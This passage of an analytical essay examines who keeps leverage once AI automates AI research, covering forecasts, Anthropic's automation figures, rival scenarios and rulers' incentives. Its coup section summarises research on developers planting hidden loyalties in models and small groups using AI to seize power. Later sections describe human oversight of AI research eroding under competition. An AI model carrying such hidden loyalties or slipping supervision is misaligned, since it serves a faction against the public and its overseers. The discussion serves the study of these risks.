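The panel has been too cautious at least once. Its members predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest software task a model could complete 80 percent of the time would take a person 3 to 4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR credited Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. The 8 percent that superforecasters gave in the pilot also looks low after METR's findings at Anthropic, though METR found a doubling at one company, not the industry-wide tripling they were asked to forecast.

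A ruler's behaviour could depend on which forecast the ruler believes. In the tax version of the exit, voice and loyalty game, the patient ruler keeps taxes low only while the yearly chance of automation is below one third. The panel's answers imply a yearly chance of less than 2 percent until 2039, so a ruler who trusted the panel would keep taxes low. A ruler who trusted the AI Futures Project would raise them now.

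### How much of the staff a company could replace

None of these forecasts is about when a company could dismiss its researchers without losing much. Lifland and colleagues compare AI alone with people who have no AI, but a company can have both. Suppose the best human team produces 100 units of research without AI, AI alone produces 120, and the two together produce 200. The forecast event would have happened, but dismissing the people would still reduce the company's research by 40 percent.

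A more useful standard is the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic does not think Claude Mythos 5.2 is close to this. Anthropic says it has met a separate threshold in the policy, for faster progress.

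According to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, Claude led none of Anthropic's model research and development in February and 26 percent in August. A straight line through these figures reaches 100 percent in January 2028. But "leading" a task means that Claude can do most of it from a general instruction while people supervise, and the tasks it does not yet lead may be harder.

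### What an owner would still need

An owner whose AI did all the research would still need customers or investors to pay for chips and electricity. If Anthropic employed 2,000 researchers at $1 million each per year, dismissing them all would save $2 billion a year, about 3 percent of the $69.8 billion it has promised to pay, mostly for compute and infrastructure, in the 12 months after September. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand, which would cover less than two years of payments at that rate.

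AI income would also depend on people to keep the machines running. If technicians and grid operators stopped work, a data centre's income would end when its backup generators ran out of fuel. Iranian oil workers had similar power over the Shah's income when they went on strike in 1978. But unlike the Shah, whose oil fields were fixed in place, an owner with data centres in several countries could move much of the work elsewhere.

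Someone would also have to supervise the research. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering in August, according to Huamani. If one person could oversee 30 agents, the company would need 1,000 supervisors. If AI did most of the checking and one person could oversee 3,000 agents, it would need ten. The owner would also need AI systems that do the work as asked, since people would otherwise have to check the results or redo the research.

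How an owner treats everyone else would then depend largely on whether it has strong rivals and whether any of the research still requires people. Three scenarios cover the main possibilities.

### Rivals automate too

If several companies automated their research at about the same time, each would still have to keep improving its models, because customers could leave for a better one. AI income would still depend on constant innovation, but that innovation would no longer give anyone a reason to employ or educate people.

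AI companies would compete by spending on compute instead of salaries. Suppose a company earns 100 billion dollars a year and spends 50 billion on chips and power. If its rivals raise their spending to 70 billion, it has to match them or fall behind, and its surplus drops from 50 billion to 30 billion. A ruler who taxed the surplus at 50 percent would collect 15 billion instead of 25 billion. If the ruler raised the tax to make up the difference, the company would have less to spend on chips and might lose its customers.

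Schools would also have to compete with data centres for public money. A new data centre could bring in revenue within a few years, while a new school would take two decades to produce a researcher, who by then would not be needed. The ruler might still pay for schools out of fear of revolt or because voters demanded them, but no longer for the sake of innovation.

Researchers would lose their leverage over companies and rulers. Many would be rich from selling shares while companies still needed them, and they could use their money in politics as other rich people do. Ordinary citizens would benefit from cheap AI and could choose between suppliers, and no single company could dictate terms to the government. But citizens would be customers of the AI industry, and their income would come from elsewhere. If AI also took over their jobs, they would depend on whatever the state chose to give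 them.

This seems the most likely outcome if automation comes within a few years, since several companies are now closely matched and followers have copied advances within months. A large lead might not last either. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training an AI that replaced researchers, and perhaps the model itself.

### One owner gets far ahead

If each advance in AI speeds up the next, a small early lead can grow. An owner far enough ahead could spend less on research and keep its prices high without worrying about rivals. Its AI would be the closest equivalent to an oil field, though with growing output. Drago and Laine's claim that AI cannot run out would then be nearly true, because nobody could drive down the model's price by selling a better one.

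Researchers would lose bargaining power because the owner would not need them and weaker companies could not offer them work of similar value. The effect on ordinary citizens would depend largely on whether the owner still answered to a government. A state that got most of its revenue from one company could hardly punish it without risking that revenue, and the company's managers would know this. The ruler might respond by taking over the company, which would give the ruler control of both the income and the most capable AI.

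In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize or abuse power have always needed others to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to run ministries, and any of them may refuse, delay or warn the public. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check. Leaders could have systems built that are openly loyal to them. Developers could build hidden loyalties into models that the army later uses. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan, break into computers or design weapons.

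Automating research makes it easier to build a hidden loyalty into an AI system. Today, an executive who wanted to do this would probably have to recruit or deceive engineers, who might go to the press. If AI did the engineering, very few people would need to know. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to make AI systems refuse to help with coups, outsiders to look for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the most capable systems.

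Staff do not always use their power for the public, as the revolt at OpenAI showed. Small groups have also carried out coups without AI, usually because most soldiers and officials waited to see who would win. But plotters could never count on this, and some coups collapsed when troops refused to act. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a strong case that replacing staff with AI would lower the risk of such refusals, though nobody can yet say by how much.

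### A small group stays indispensable

AI may also take over nearly all the research and leave a few tasks that only people can do. Each person who can do them might then have far more leverage than any researcher has today. Suppose research protects $50 billion of a company's yearly income. That is $5 million for each of 10,000 researchers. If the company instead needs all of 20 remaining people, a single departure could put the whole $50 billion at risk.

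A group this small would also be hard to divide. If 5,000 researchers want a free press, a ruler can make separate offers to most of them and let the rest go. If the ruler needs every one of 20 researchers, a single person who refuses money can hold up the research. Twenty people can also reach an agreement with each other more easily than 5,000 can.

But the ruler could watch 20 researchers more easily, and could have guards follow each of them and restrict their families' travel. The ruler could also afford to pay each of them 500 million dollars a year, which would cost 10 billion, a fifth of the income they protect. Most people would probably accept. If one researcher in 100 would risk a career for other people's rights, as Sakharov did, the chance that a group of 20 includes at least one is only 18 percent. The ruler could lower that chance further by promoting people who had shown no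 interest in politics.

The group would need successors, which gives the ruler some reason to educate people. If each member works for 20 years, a group of 20 needs one new member a year. Even if only one trainee in 500 developed the necessary judgement, the country would need to train only 500 people a year, about as many as a small college admits. The training might be expensive, because AI would have taken over the junior jobs in which researchers now learn their judgement. But the country would not need a good school in every village, unless the ruler could find those 500 only by searching the whole population.

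So these 20 people could live extremely well while the public gained nothing. As in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, a ruler who has to satisfy only a few people can reward them with money instead of public goods.

### Limits outside the laboratory

A much larger group of people could remain important because they decide how organisations use AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it affects society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Improving the trials requires regulators, hospitals and patients to change what they do.

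Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of automated research seriously. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks, and they plan to keep testing whether agents can do open-ended research. They are founding an organisation to study these limits, so they have some interest in the limits being important, but the 2026 tests of agents working alone support their view.

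If they are right, AI income would depend on doctors, managers, judges and officials, who far outnumber the employees of any laboratory. An owner cannot earn much from a medical model that hospitals refuse to use. These professions would therefore keep some leverage even after research is automated.

Two things weaken that protection. First, an owner who exports AI depends on organisations abroad, so if 90 percent of its customers are foreign, the ruler has little financial reason to please local doctors. Second, Kapoor and colleagues want to reform existing institutions so that AI's benefits arrive faster, and each successful reform could remove an obstacle that had given somebody leverage. A ruler might remove obstacles less carefully, by ordering state hospitals to use the model or by weakening the professions that object.

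Even assuming that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold, the superforecasters in METR's pilot gave much lower chances than the experts did of extreme effects, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, citing technical and physical barriers and human intervention. The pilot had only 18 participants, and their estimates sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so it is better evidence of disagreement than of who is right.

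### Supervision kept by choice

A company may also keep people in charge of research even after AI can do it without them. Anthropic has said it does not expect to be able to safely let Claude design successive models without meaningful supervision. If it keeps to that, it will still need some of its staff for as long as it considers unsupervised research unsafe.

Supervisors of automated research have less leverage than researchers with a rare skill. Losing those researchers makes the research worse whatever the owner decides, but an owner who loses supervisors can hire others, or continue without any and accept the risk. Supervisors can therefore get at most what the owner is willing to pay to avoid that risk.

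Competition makes it harder for a company to keep human checks on its AI research. Suppose two companies start level, and one cuts the cost of a given level of AI performance 13-fold a year. If human checks make the other company's progress a fifth slower, its AI costs 67 percent more for the same performance after one year, and 2.8 times as much after two. It would soon have to drop some checks or lose customers. A company without strong rivals could keep its checks, but it would not have to.

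Anthropic does not promise to bear such costs alone. Zinner quotes its policy on its more demanding recommendations for the industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, quotes the company's view that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree. Stokel-Walker notes in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026) that no treaty obliges them to. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told him that the company's call for such an agreement was not genuine. In November, the Future of Life Institute accused the company of adding to the danger it warns about, in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

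Supervision can also fail while it formally continues. Anthropic tells investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work, and admits that it has noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Its policy includes a plan to record critical development work and use AI to look for threats from human and AI insiders. This could help catch a thief or an engineer building a hidden loyalty into a model, but worse managers could also use it to catch an employee who was about to warn the public.

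Supervisors would protect the public better if the owner could not dismiss them. A law could require inspectors from outside the company to approve each new model, and courts could punish an owner who went ahead without their approval. The inspectors' power would then come from the law and would last even if AI could do all of the research. But this works only where courts and legislatures are independent of the person who benefits from the income. A ruler who appoints the inspectors can replace any who object, so they might protect him from faulty AI without limiting his power over the public.
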